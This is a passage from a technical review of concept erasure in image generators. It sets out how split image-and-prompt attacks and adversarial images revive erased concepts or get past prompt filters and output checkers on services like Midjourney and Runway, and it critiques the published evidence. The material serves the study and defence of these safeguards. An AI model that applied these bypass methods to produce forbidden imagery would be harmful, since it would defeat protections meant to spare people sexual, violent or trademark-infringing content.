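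AdvUnlearn's coverage is limited even among text inputs. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with Van Gogh's style erased, CCE's free vectors succeeded 28% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 2%. For garbage trucks, the rates were 44% and 8%. Part of AdvUnlearn's weakness against new inputs therefore comes from how narrowly it searched, not from the use of images.

### M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues published M-ErasureBench in December 2025 to compare three kinds of input on the same erased models. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase each of ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each class they made 150 pictures from five short prompts and 30 random seeds. The reproduction rate is the share of pictures in which GroundingDINO, an object detector, detected the erased class.

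The first kind of input is text, either a plain prompt or an adversarial one made with Ring-A-Bell. The second is a learned embedding, a vector that a program fits to a reference picture and inserts into a prompt like a word. "White-box" means the program fitted the vector on the erased model, and "surrogate" means it used the original model as a stand-in for the erased one.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
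|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, surrogate | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |

The original model's rate was 96.1% with plain prompts. Receler's adversarial training evidently works against Ring-A-Bell on average, but the results vary widely by object. With adversarial prompts, automobiles reappeared in 78.9% of Receler's images, and cats, deer and horses in none.

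A learned embedding comes from a picture but enters the model as text. The high white-box rates in this table therefore reflect erasure failing on text, the input it acts on, and don't support the argument that images bypass it.

The third kind of input is a latent inverted from a picture of, say, an airplane, from which the erased model then generates a new picture. Weng and colleagues tried four prompts with this method, and they appear to have used the same prompt for inversion and generation:

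| Inversion model and prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Erased model, "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Erased model, "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Erased model, concept's name | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Original model, concept's name | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from the first row, where the prompt was empty, the same erased model performed both the inversion and the generation, and every starting picture already showed the concept. Inversion is meant to reproduce a picture, so a high rate in this row shows little more than that inversion worked.

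Receler's results fit this argument. Its adversarial training kept it at 14.8% on adversarial prompts, far below ESD's 66.7%, but it did no better than ESD when the attack used inverted latents and an empty prompt.

For UCE, prompting with the erased concept's name brought the concept back almost twice as often as prompting with the word "object". This would make sense if UCE had mapped the name to something close to an empty prompt. Guidance would then have little to exaggerate, and the picture would pass through almost unchanged, as in the middle row of the one-number example. For ESD and Receler, the name brought the concept back much less often than an empty prompt did, but the word "object" lowered the rate slightly more. Guidance towards almost any word may spoil a reconstruction, so these results don't isolate the effect of ESD and Receler's active steering.

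The last row is the closest to a split attack prepared on a proxy model, because its latent was made without the erased model and its prompt names the concept. Its reproduction rates were 13 to 16 points higher than those for plain prompts. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the headline result suggests. The test used no optimization beyond the inversion, so an attack such as RECALL could do better.

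In a further test with an empty prompt, Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4. The rates rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler, but fell from 95.2% to 78.1% for UCE, although the paper describes them as consistently higher than with version 1.4. Weng and colleagues suggest that latents from another model fall outside the region where the erased models learned to suppress the concept, which is the fourth step of the argument. UCE may have behaved differently because it involves no training on latents and so has no such region, but with three methods and one alternative model, this is a guess. The same paper proposes a defence, IRECE, which alters the latent during generation.

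### What a successful inversion proves

TINA also starts from pictures of the erased concept and uses an empty prompt. Ordinary inversion works out each noisier latent z_t from a noise prediction made at the previous latent, because the prediction at z_t isn't available until z_t is known. The small errors accumulate. TINA instead adjusts z_t by gradient descent until it satisfies the exact relation

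z_t = C₁ · z_{t−1} + C₂ · e_θ(z_t, t, empty prompt)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants set by the noise schedule. Against AdvUnlearn, *TINA* reports success rates of 78.87% for nudity and 70% for Van Gogh's style, compared with 23.24% and 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The nudity result is less surprising than it looks, given that AdvUnlearn doesn't alter the U-Net.

The paper also reports that ordinary inversion with an empty prompt often fails to restore the concept, which seems to contradict M-ErasureBench. The two tests probably use different criteria for success. Ordinary inversion kept the composition of the Van Gogh pictures but blurred the brushwork. A style classifier would mark that as a failure, while an object detector could still find an airplane in an equally blurred picture.

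In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested whether random sampling could plausibly produce the latents that inversion finds. They inverted pictures of six erased concepts in models altered by nine erasure methods, and measured how far the likelihoods of the resulting latents were from those of random noise. They then divided this distance by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means that, by this measure, latents for the erased concept are as close to random noise as latents for everyday photographs. Thorough erasure should give a high ratio.

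The highest ratio Rusanovsky and colleagues found was 2.49, for ESD with parachutes erased, and many methods scored about the same as the model with nothing erased. They conclude that the erased models still retain the concepts.

Their other results leave room for doubt. Reconstruction was better for parachutes, which have large smooth areas, than for Van Gogh's brushstrokes or the bricks of churches. This suggests that reconstruction quality depends partly on how much fine texture a picture has. They also found that many different latents produced the same picture. They take this as a sign that complete erasure may be intractable, but it might equally mean that a latent can hold enough of a picture for a model to reproduce it, even if the model contains little information about the subject. The invented-object test suggested for RECALL would help decide between these readings.

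TINA did worst, however, on a STEREO model with Van Gogh's style erased, where it succeeded only 44% of the time. The failed images kept the composition but lost the style. If inversion could make any model reproduce any picture, the style should have survived too. Here the erasure does seem to have damaged the model's ability to draw the concept, as the completion test also suggested.

### PReMA and its one-layer argument

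PReMA, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, approaches the same question from ordinary image editors. It changes only the image, under a fixed and harmless prompt such as an instruction to make the clothes black. With white-box access, it searches for an input image x that minimizes

‖ [ G(x, m, p) − x_target ] ⊙ m ‖²

where G is the editor, p the fixed prompt, x_target a picture of the content the attacker wants, and m a mask marking the area to compare. The formula sets no limit on how far x may change. This matters most in PReMA's style-transfer test, where the mask covers the whole picture and the attacker could in principle supply something close to the target.

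The main experiments used inpainting versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 and of Kandinsky 2.1 and 2.2, another family of generators. For sexual content, the attack's success rate, averaged over two detectors, was 64% on both Stable Diffusion models, 44% on Kandinsky 2.1 and 37% on Kandinsky 2.2. For disturbing content, it ranged from 55% to 63%. The detectors sometimes disagreed widely. For example, one flagged 80% of the sexual outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other flagged 48%.

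On that model, the finished images worked 53% to 62% of the time with four prompts that the search had not used, almost as often as with the original prompt (62% and 63%). The attack's success apparently depended almost entirely on the image. None of the four editors had undergone concept erasure, so PReMA can show that an image may override a harmless prompt, but not that it can revive an erased concept.

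Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that the right image can produce any output under any prompt. They consider a denoiser with one cross-attention layer, where the prompt fixes the keys K and values V and the image determines the queries Q. To find the image that gives a desired output, they divide the output by V, take the logarithm to undo the softmax, and then divide by K and by the matrix W_Q. They conclude that a suitable image exists and extend this conclusion to many layers and steps without a further derivation.

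The inversions don't hold in general. V and K each have one row per token and one column per feature, so they are usually not square and have no ordinary inverse. More fundamentally, softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is always a weighted average of the values, whatever the image.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose values contain 0.1 and 0.4 of a parachute. If the first token has weight w, the output is 0.1w + 0.4(1 − w), which must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. An output of 0.8 would require w to be about −1.33, but a negative number has no real logarithm, so no image can produce that output through this layer.

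The one-layer argument even favours the defender when the model has been erased. If UCE has reduced the parachute content of every value to zero, any weighted average of the values also has no parachute content, so the layer can't produce a parachute from any image. A parachute supplied by the image can survive only through parts of the U-Net that the one-layer model omits: the features to which the U-Net adds the attention output, and the self-attention and convolution layers that process those features.

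## What happens when the prompt and the output are filtered separately?

An online image generator may have both a prompt filter and an output checker. When these work separately, neither checks what the user is asking the generator to do with an uploaded image.

Suppose a coffee company's trademark is a blue triangle inside an orange ring, and a design service forbids copies of it. A user uploads a picture of a shop sign with a plain orange ring and types "put a blue triangle inside the ring". Together, the picture and the text specify the logo, even though the ring alone isn't the trademark and the words describe ordinary shapes.

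A stricter prompt filter can't solve this problem. It checks only the words, so it must treat this prompt the same way whatever image comes with it. If it accepts the prompt, an attacker can generate the logo, but if it refuses, it also blocks a teacher who is editing a geometry diagram. A filter that checked only the uploaded image would have the same trade-off with the ring.

The output checker has a better chance of catching the logo, because the finished picture contains all of it. But the checker must be able to recognize the logo, and Stable Diffusion's built-in checker only compares pictures with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, none of them trademarks. Even a checker that recognized the logo couldn't distinguish a new copy from the company's own photograph of its café, which an employee had asked the service to brighten, because the difference is in the inputs. Some services now check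 the inputs too. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor that checks all the text and images going into the generator.

### How much the uploaded image counts

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how much the uploaded image affects whether commercial image editors accept a request. The study paired 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions each. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused 87.1% of requests with a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 81.6%. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the image changed the acceptance rate by less than half a percentage point.

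The editors do take the image into account to some extent. Both refused neutral edits more often when the image was unsafe, by 14 and 16 percentage points. Across all instructions, the gap in refusal rates between safe and unsafe images exceeded 40 points for sexual content, where image classifiers are most mature. For hateful content, OpenAI's model accepted slightly more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether an editor should refuse to brighten a violent photograph.

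In these tests, at least one input was usually harmful by itself, unlike in the trademark example. Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Editing Intent Is Split* that GPT Image 2 accepted 18.0% of harmful edits when the text stated the whole request, but 68.3% when the request was split between the text and an image.

### A separate attack for each check

MMA-Diffusion, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, is the earliest two-part attack in this literature. It makes little use of the combined meaning of its text and image. Yang, Gao and colleagues propose using the text alone against a service that has only a prompt filter, the image alone against one that has only an output checker, and both against a service that has both.

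In late 2023, they tested the text part of the attack on two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They submitted ten adversarial prompts for each of 30 forbidden requests. A request counted as a success if at least one of its prompts passed moderation and produced a picture that human judges accepted as good and faithful to the request. The success rate was 83% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

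Allowing ten attempts raises these rates considerably. On Midjourney, 22% of the prompts for sexual content passed moderation, and 18% of the prompts that passed produced it, so about 4% of the individual prompts succeeded. The 30 requests also included pictures of well-known people, and all the prompts for those pictures passed Midjourney's moderation.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. When Peng and colleagues tested the text part of MMA-Diffusion on a 2025 version of Midjourney, only 33% of its prompts for violent content and 16% of those for sexual content got past the filter.

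Yang, Gao and colleagues tested adversarial images and adversarial prompts together on Stable Diffusion with its built-in output checker. The adversarial images succeeded in 88.5% of cases with ordinary prompts and 85.5% with adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompt therefore did not help against the checker, and its only use in the combination is to pass a prompt filter.

U3-Attack has the same two-part design, with reusable parts. Yan and colleagues tested it on Runway's inpainting service, which has both a prompt filter and an output checker. Each of the 61 cases counted as a success if at least one of four images got through and a detector judged it unsafe. The success rate was 36.1%, 39.3% or 32.8%, depending on which of three detectors was used.

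The paper's abstract reports a fourfold gain over MMA-Diffusion on this service. Based on the margins in the paper, MMA-Diffusion appears to have succeeded in five, six and seven cases under the three detectors, compared with 22, 24 and 20 for U3-Attack. The gain is therefore at least fourfold under two detectors and just under threefold under the third. Because the baseline counts are so small, two more MMA-Diffusion successes under the second detector would have reduced the gain there from fourfold to threefold.

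Yan and colleagues also tested the text part alone on text-to-image services. The attack succeeded in at least one of four pictures for 70.6% of prompts on Leonardo.Ai, 53.9% on Runway and 37.6% on DALL·E 3. The Runway rate is higher than any rate for the two-part attack on Runway's inpainting service. The tasks and prompts differed, so this doesn't show that adding the image made the attack worse, but a two-part attack also has to pass two checks.

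### Known and unknown output checkers

Papers disagree on whether MMA-Diffusion's image part can defeat an output checker. Shi and colleagues list it as unable to do so in a table comparing attacks, but they acknowledge in their introduction that it can if the attacker has white-box access to the checker, including its internal scores and thresholds.

The results depend on that access. Yang, Gao and colleagues optimized their images against Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, then tried the same images on two detectors that they hadn't used in the optimization, MHSC and Q16. Yan and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added U3-Attack. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of four pictures succeeded:

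| Attack and experiment | Built-in checker (known) | MHSC (unseen) | Q16 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, original test | 88.5 | 30.9 | 20.0 |
| MMA-Diffusion, repeated by Yan and colleagues | 83.6 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| U3-Attack | 98.4 | 54.1 | 36.1 |

MMA-Diffusion's image attack usually defeats the checker it has access to, but usually fails against others. It is therefore likely to work against a service that uses the public checker, and unlikely to if the attacker doesn't know the checker.

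U3-Attack did better against unseen checkers, though not reliably. When all four images had to succeed, its success rate was still 95.1% against the built-in checker, but against Q16 it worked in only three of 61 cases, one fewer than MMA-Diffusion.

Mirage, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed for unknown output checkers, where the attacker learns only whether each picture gets through. Because the prompt stays the same, a prompt filter has nothing new to detect. Shi and colleagues tested Mirage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 2.2, each with three different output checkers. They specified the forbidden content with either one of 100 written descriptions or one of 200 pictures. Success rates ranged from 51% to 96% for the descriptions and from 18% to 98% for the pictures.

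The checkers' performance depended on the generator. A vision transformer that classifies whole pictures as safe or unsafe limited the attack's success rate to 18% and 28% on the two Stable Diffusion models when the target was a picture. On Kandinsky 2.2, every attack got past it within the 20 attempts allowed.

These success rates come from a weaker test than the human judging used for MMA-Diffusion. A Mirage picture counted as a success if it passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target exceeded a threshold. If the target is a red parachute over a lake and the generator draws a red balloon over a lake, a parachute checker would be right to pass the picture, but it might still be similar enough to the target to count as a success. Some of Mirage's successes could therefore be pictures that the checker judged correctly.

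### Dividing a request between the inputs

MPDA is closer to the trademark example than the other attacks, because it divides the meaning of a forbidden request between an image and a prompt. Peng and colleagues tested it in September 2025 on three commercial services, with 200 prompts for violent content and 200 for sexual content. The table compares the percentage of requests that passed each service's filters with the results for PGJ, a text-only attack:

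| Service | Violent: PGJ | Violent: MPDA | Sexual: PGJ | Sexual: MPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 83 | 92 | 54 | 83 |
| CogView | 85 | 86 | 97 | 94 |
| Wan-T2I | 96 | 97 | 93 | 92 |

MPDA has a clear advantage only on Midjourney. The other two services let almost as many text-only requests through, or slightly more.

Passing the filters doesn't guarantee a harmful picture. Both detectors used to judge the pictures flagged those from MPDA's sexual prompts more often than those from PGJ's. On CogView, for example, one detector flagged 35.8% of the MPDA requests that passed, compared with 9.3% for PGJ.

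Peng and colleagues also ran MPDA on Midjourney without the image, using a language model to reword the whole request. The pass rate fell from 92% to 82% for violent content and from 83% to 43% for sexual content. But the text-only requests that did pass were more likely to produce harmful pictures, so the two effects partly cancel. Multiplying the pass rate by the share of harmful results gives the overall success rate:

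| Content and detector | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, Q16 | 62% | 68% |
| Violent, MHSC | 72% | 72% |
| Sexual, stricter detector | 23% | 36% |
| Sexual, more lenient detector | 35% | 61% |

The adversarial image helps the attack with either of the two detectors for sexual content, although the paper's tables label those detectors inconsistently. The image adds 12 to 26 points for sexual content and at most 6 for violence.

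Peng and colleagues conclude that safety filters have difficulty relating an input image to the text, and the sexual-content results on Midjourney are consistent with this. For violence, and on the other two services, rewording the prompt alone got most requests through, which is a weakness in how the filters process text. Because Midjourney's filters are proprietary, the experiment can't establish whether they process the two inputs separately or process them together but poorly.

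### Getting past a filter and reviving a concept

For a generator with a filter and a checker, the chance that a forbidden picture reaches the user is the product of three probabilities:

P(filter accepts) × P(generator draws the concept) × P(checker accepts)

The second probability applies to requests that pass the filter, and the third to pictures that show the concept. Filters lower the first probability and checkers lower the third, but neither changes what the generator can draw. An ordinary generator will draw a parachute once the request gets past the filter. Erasure lowers the second probability, so an attack on an erased model has to make the generator draw something it otherwise wouldn't.

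Yan and colleagues measured the difference with U3-Attack's text part, using 280 prompts for sexual content and no input image. They generated two pictures from each prompt and averaged the results over three detectors. At least one picture succeeded for 95.0% of prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30.8% on ESD. Both pictures succeeded for 79.5% of prompts on the unprotected model and 6.5% on ESD.

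On ESD, U3-Attack reached 30.8% and MMA-Diffusion's text part reached 30.1%, a much smaller gap than on Runway. One likely reason is that both methods search for wording that the text encoder treats as equivalent to the forbidden words. A filter that looks for particular words may miss this wording, but an erased model receives the encoded prompt and should respond much as it would to the original. If so, the 30.8% mostly reflects how often ESD fails on prompts that use the forbidden words directly. Yan and colleagues didn't report that rate, which would be the natural baseline.

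A generator can also be unable to produce some content even if no concept has been erased from it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 had no filter, so every MPDA request passed, but the two detectors flagged the output for only 39.1% and 75.8% of the sexual requests. Peng and colleagues attribute the harmless results to the removal of explicit pictures from the training data.

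None of the papers that introduced MMA-Diffusion, U3-Attack, MPDA and Mirage tested an adversarial image and a prompt together on an erased model. So the attacks' high success rates against filters and checkers are not evidence that a split attack can defeat erasure.

Successful attacks on erased models also don't show that the resulting pictures would get past an output checker. RECALL's nudity tests counted an attack as successful when NudeNet detected nudity, so a service that used NudeNet as its output checker, with the same threshold, would have blocked every successful picture. Mirage, by contrast, succeeds only if the checker accepts the picture. An attack on a service with both defences would have to restore the concept clearly enough for a person to recognize it, but without the checker detecting it. These aims conflict because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a picture that matches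 the forbidden target more closely is easier to detect.

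## What access do these attacks need, and which generators have been tested?

RECALL computes gradients through the erased model's U-Net, so it requires the model's weights. REFORGE does its calculations on a public proxy model and sends the target only the finished image and the prompt. The table compares both attacks with IVO, which optimizes the starting latent, and BEAP, the text-only attack in which a language model writes the prompts.

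| Attack | Erased model's weights | Other generator needed | Pictures of the concept needed | Most pictures generated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECALL | Yes | None | One | About 50 |
| IVO | Yes | The original model | Five | 30 |
| REFORGE | No | A public proxy | One | 10 |
| BEAP | No | None | None | 100 |

REFORGE's limit of ten generations is less restrictive than it looks, because all ten use the same finished image and prompt. SneakyPrompt learns from the target's responses and can learn very little from only ten. Zou and colleagues gave every attack the same limit, which may be one reason SneakyPrompt did worse than the plain prompt in their experiment.

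### What the attacker gains

Liu and colleagues consider white-box access realistic because many applications run on public versions of Stable Diffusion. But an attacker who can download an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also download the original, which still draws the erased concepts, such as parachutes. Liu and colleagues also made most of their reference images with an uncensored variant of FLUX, a newer generator, and an attacker who has that variant could use it to make the final picture directly.

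RECALL would be more useful to an attacker if a developer had erased a concept before release and kept the original model private. With one picture in a little-known painter's style, the attacker might get the model to paint new subjects in that style. But anyone with the weights can also retrain them. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports restoring erased concepts in FLUX with 200 steps of fine-tuning, which changed only 3.57 MB of parameters. Each new picture then took about half a minute, with no further search. For downloadable models, RECALL is therefore more useful as a test of erasure than as a practical attack.

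REFORGE is better suited to closed services, and Zou and colleagues describe it as applicable to them. However, they tested it on erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 running on their own computer. The proxy was evidently Stable Diffusion 1.4 too, since they chose the attention layers for the mask from that model's sixteen. The proxy and the targets therefore shared an image encoder, so an image whose latent was close to the reference's on the proxy was equally close on the target. A service may use a different encoder, although an image that visibly resembles the reference would probably still carry some of the concept.

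The service would also have to start generation from the uploaded image, at a noise level that leaves enough of it intact, and accept a prompt that names the erased concept. A prompt filter could reject "Van Gogh", for example. The tests on filtered services described earlier used other attacks, so REFORGE's success rate against a real service is unknown.

### Running times

Liu and colleagues report that, on a server with eight H100 graphics processors, RECALL took an average of about 65 seconds across three concepts, compared with 140 for UnlearnDiffAtk and 340 for a version of P4D. For nudity alone, RECALL took 64 seconds and UnlearnDiffAtk 232. If the average weights the three concepts equally, UnlearnDiffAtk averaged only about 94 seconds on the other two, so most of RECALL's advantage over it comes from nudity.

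REFORGE took about 35 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, compared with 290 to 1,000 seconds for the text-only attacks that Zou and colleagues timed.

RECALL's reported attack time is nearly twice REFORGE's, but the two are not directly comparable because the papers used different hardware and timed different things. Liu and colleagues counted only attacks that needed optimization and eventually succeeded, while Zou and colleagues timed the preparation of each adversarial example, whether or not it worked. Leaving out failures can greatly understate the time needed per success. For example, if an attack takes 60 seconds when it succeeds and 200 when it fails, and half of its attempts fail, each success takes an average of 260 seconds.

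One REFORGE image was reused across the six erased models in the experiment, so the time to make it averaged about six seconds per model, whereas RECALL has to search again for each model. Neither attack's time appears to include finding or generating the reference image. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same hardware and divide each attack's total time, including failed attempts, by its number of successes.

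### Testing a model before release

RECALL's access requirements are no obstacle for a developer checking an erasure, who already has the weights, the original model and any number of reference images. Liu and colleagues recommend it to model owners for finding failures before release. At 65 seconds each, 50 parachute prompts would take just under an hour, or longer if many attempts failed.

A developer can prepare a set of REFORGE images once and use it to test every new version of the model. But if the developer also trains on those images, the model may learn to resist them without becoming any safer against others. RECALL is harder to overfit to because it makes new images for each version. An outside auditor without the weights could use only REFORGE or another attack that doesn't need them. Liu and colleagues list a version of RECALL for such auditors as future work.

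Choosing the wrong attack can make a weak erasure look strong. Li and colleagues ran five attacks on the same nine erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 80 prompts for each of six concepts. These are the average success rates, in per cent, for all nine models and for two of them:

| Attack | All nine models | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 7.31 | 6.88 | 3.33 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 11.11 | 18.54 | 1.67 |
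| UnlearnDiffAtk | 52.22 | 58.11 | 25.65 |
| IVO | 70.42 | 94.17 | 57.50 |
| RECALL | 71.27 | 85.63 | 62.08 |

An auditor who used only P4D would have passed the ESD models, even though RECALL and IVO restored the concept in most attempts. P4D may also have been poorly configured for this experiment, since it succeeded 17.08% of the time against UCE, while plain prompts from the same collection produced the concept about 31% of the time. Li and colleagues define a model's resistance by the most successful attack against it. This is a sensible rule for an audit, as long as the attacks include the plain prompt and the unaltered reference image.

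The purpose of the audit determines what counts as a failure. If a company has promised that its product won't produce a certain trademark, copying the trademark from the uploaded image is as bad as generating it from the model's weights. If the company has to show that the weights no longer contain an artist's style, a style copied from the uploaded image is a false alarm, and the audit needs the controls suggested earlier to distinguish copied content from content still stored in the weights.

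### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its successors

The main experiments on RECALL and REFORGE both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Renyang Liu co-wrote both papers, so the comparison by Li and colleagues is useful independent evidence that RECALL works, but it also used version 1.4.

Liu and colleagues also tried RECALL on versions 2.0 and 2.1 after erasure with UCE. It succeeded in 70% and 68% of attempts for nudity, 92% and 94% for churches, and 96% and 98% for parachutes. Van Gogh's style returned every time on both versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack extends to "more advanced and diverse diffusion model architectures", but both versions are still latent diffusion models with a U-Net. They tested only one erasure method. They also reported no results for plain prompts or unaltered references, so the experiment can't show how much the optimization contributed.

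### Erasure in flow-matching models

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 differ more from version 1.4. They replace the U-Net with a transformer and use flow matching, which mixes a latent z with noise e along a straight line:

z_σ = (1 − σ) · z + σ · e

The noise share σ runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity e − z, which points from image to noise. The program generates a picture by starting from pure noise and following this velocity backwards.

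Erasure researchers have been slow to adopt these models. Li and colleagues listed 23 erasure methods, including their own, and checked which generators each method's paper or official code covered. Twenty covered the first version of Stable Diffusion, six covered FLUX and two covered Stable Diffusion 3.

ESD can be adapted to flow-matching models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) rewrites its loss with velocities, and both Jiang and colleagues and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) report results for ESD on FLUX. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with flow matching because ESD works on predicted noise, but this is true only of the original formula. Other methods were designed for flow-matching models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training. *FlowErase-OPD* erases concepts one at a time in separate models, then trains a single add-on to imitate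 them all. *FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning, rewarding images that match a version of the prompt with the concept removed.

Erasure methods that work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't necessarily work on version 3. Li and colleagues adapted several of them to version 3 and measured how often the concept was absent from images when the prompt asked for it, averaged over six concepts. The last column gives the CLIP score on ordinary captions, which falls if the model gets worse at drawing other things. SalUn retrains only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the concept.

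| Method | Concept absent, version 1.4 (%) | Concept absent, version 3 (%) | CLIP score, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 14.17 | 31.42 | 25.37 |
| UCE | 68.67 | 35.08 | 25.36 |
| ESD | 86.00 | 95.83 | 21.36 |
| SalUn | 86.67 | 92.75 | 25.82 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.17 | 97.75 | 15.16 |

UCE had almost no effect on version 3. Plain prompts still produced the concept about 65% of the time, so an attack on the edited model would have little to restore. UCE's weak result may depend on the generator or on how Li and colleagues adapted the method, since *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* found that UCE suppressed most objects on FLUX. ConceptPrune erased the concept, but by damaging the whole model.

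### Attacks on erased flow-matching models

The published attacks on erased FLUX models change the prompt or the weights. Jiang and colleagues write that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on FLUX, but their results are mixed. Ring-A-Bell, which relies on a vector for the concept, often did no better than the plain prompt. They found that the words closest to this vector in T5, the text encoder that FLUX uses, were unrelated to the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in 64% to 98% of cases across seven erased models, 1 to 19 percentage points below Jiang and colleagues' own fine-tuning attack.

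Van Gogh's style was harder to restore. Even with the best attack, a classifier ranked him first in only 24% of pictures. Jiang and colleagues don't give the rate for unmodified FLUX on these prompts, so the rate may be low because FLUX isn't very good at his style.

*FlowErase-RL* reports much better resistance. After erasure with its method, UnlearnDiffAtk produced 4.91% as many exposed body parts as on the unerased model, compared with 71.31% for ESD. These figures are ratios of counts, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates reported elsewhere. All the attacks in that test used text alone.

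No test of a split attack on an erased flow-matching model appears to have been published. RECALL would probably need few changes, because it requires an image encoder, a noising formula and a network with gradients, all of which FLUX has. Its loss would behave differently, though. Suppose the two latents receive the same noise, and let c again stand for the network's correction, the difference between the clean latent it expects and the actual one. Comparing velocities instead of noise predictions gives

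L = ‖ (z_ref − z_adv) + (c_ref − c_adv) / σ ‖²

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the loss could be zero for two unrelated pictures that the model would leave unchanged. Here, the loss is the squared distance between their latents, much as in REFORGE. This difference doesn't predict whether the attack would succeed, but it means we can't assume that success rates from version 1.4 carry over.

REFORGE depends more on the older design, because its mask comes from cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. FLUX instead puts text and image tokens through the same attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found that the attention weights in those layers still link each word to parts of the picture, so a similar mask should be possible. The rest of REFORGE uses only an image encoder.

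A prompt search can also take longer on FLUX. FLUX's T5 text encoder can output nearly 18 times as many numbers for a prompt as the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Jiang and colleagues report that optimizing one prompt on FLUX can take more than 20 minutes on an H20 graphics processor. An image search doesn't have to optimize those numbers, so its speed advantage could be larger on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

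### Single-sequence generators and editing models

Autoregressive generators have no noisy latent. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens and, as *Obliviate* (2026) explains, predict each token from the prompt and the image tokens before it. RECALL's loss compares noise predictions, which these generators don't make, so it has no direct equivalent for them. An uploaded image would enter the sequence as earlier tokens, alongside the words of the prompt.

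*EAR* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic study of erasure for these generators, and *Obliviate* followed a year later. There appears to be no published test of a split attack on either method.

The same gap exists for current editing models, and a search of preprints in December 2026 found no split attack on an erased one. Some of these editors, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, start the new picture from noise and read the uploaded one as additional tokens. No noise is added to the uploaded picture, so a parachute in it stays fully visible to the model throughout generation. An editor is also supposed to keep that parachute when the user asks for a different sky, so a test of whether the model can still draw one would have to ask for something the upload doesn't contain, such as a second parachute seen from below.

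## Which defences take the image and the prompt together?

If an attacker supplies a picture of a parachute with a prompt that names one, the developer can defend against it by training the generator on such pictures beforehand, overwriting the parachute while the generator is running, or having a moderator check the request or the finished picture. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but none of the main experiments below tested the combination of an optimized image and a prompt that RECALL and REFORGE use.

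### What a better text encoder leaves open

Some of the strongest recent defences still act on text alone. *TEA* retrains only the text encoder. A language model writes 50 prompts that contain the concept and five harmless versions of each. A small discriminator network learns to tell the encoded concept prompts from the encoded harmless ones, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the harmless prompts close to their original encodings.

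Training *TEA* takes about five seconds. On three collections of adversarial prompts for nudity, it lowered the average attack success rate from 92.58% on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.14%. AdvUnlearn reached 1.38% but needed about 15 hours of training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, *TEA* lowered the rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) also train the text encoder, which takes four minutes, but they acknowledge that the CCE attack still defeats their method.

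*TEA* justifies its approach with an inequality:

R(concept prompts) ≤ R(harmless prompts) + ½ · d

R is the probability that the output shows the concept, and d measures how well a classifier can separate the two kinds of encoded prompt. The proof assumes that the sampling noise is independent of the prompt, as it is when generation starts from random noise. In that case, harmless prompts almost never produce a parachute, so the first term on the right is close to zero, and a small d is enough to keep parachutes out of the output.

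The same reasoning applies to any one supplied image, but the first term, R(harmless prompts), becomes the chance that the image and a harmless prompt together produce a parachute. If that chance is 60% and ½ · d is 5 percentage points, the inequality allows a rate of up to 65%. It guarantees only that naming the parachute adds little to the rate the image already produces with harmless prompts. If the attacker chooses a different image for each prompt, the independence assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

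All the attacks in *TEA*'s experiments, including those with white-box access, changed only the prompt. Because the U-Net is unchanged, editing a photograph with a harmless prompt should work much as before, but a supplied parachute could also get through.

### Training on pictures of the concept

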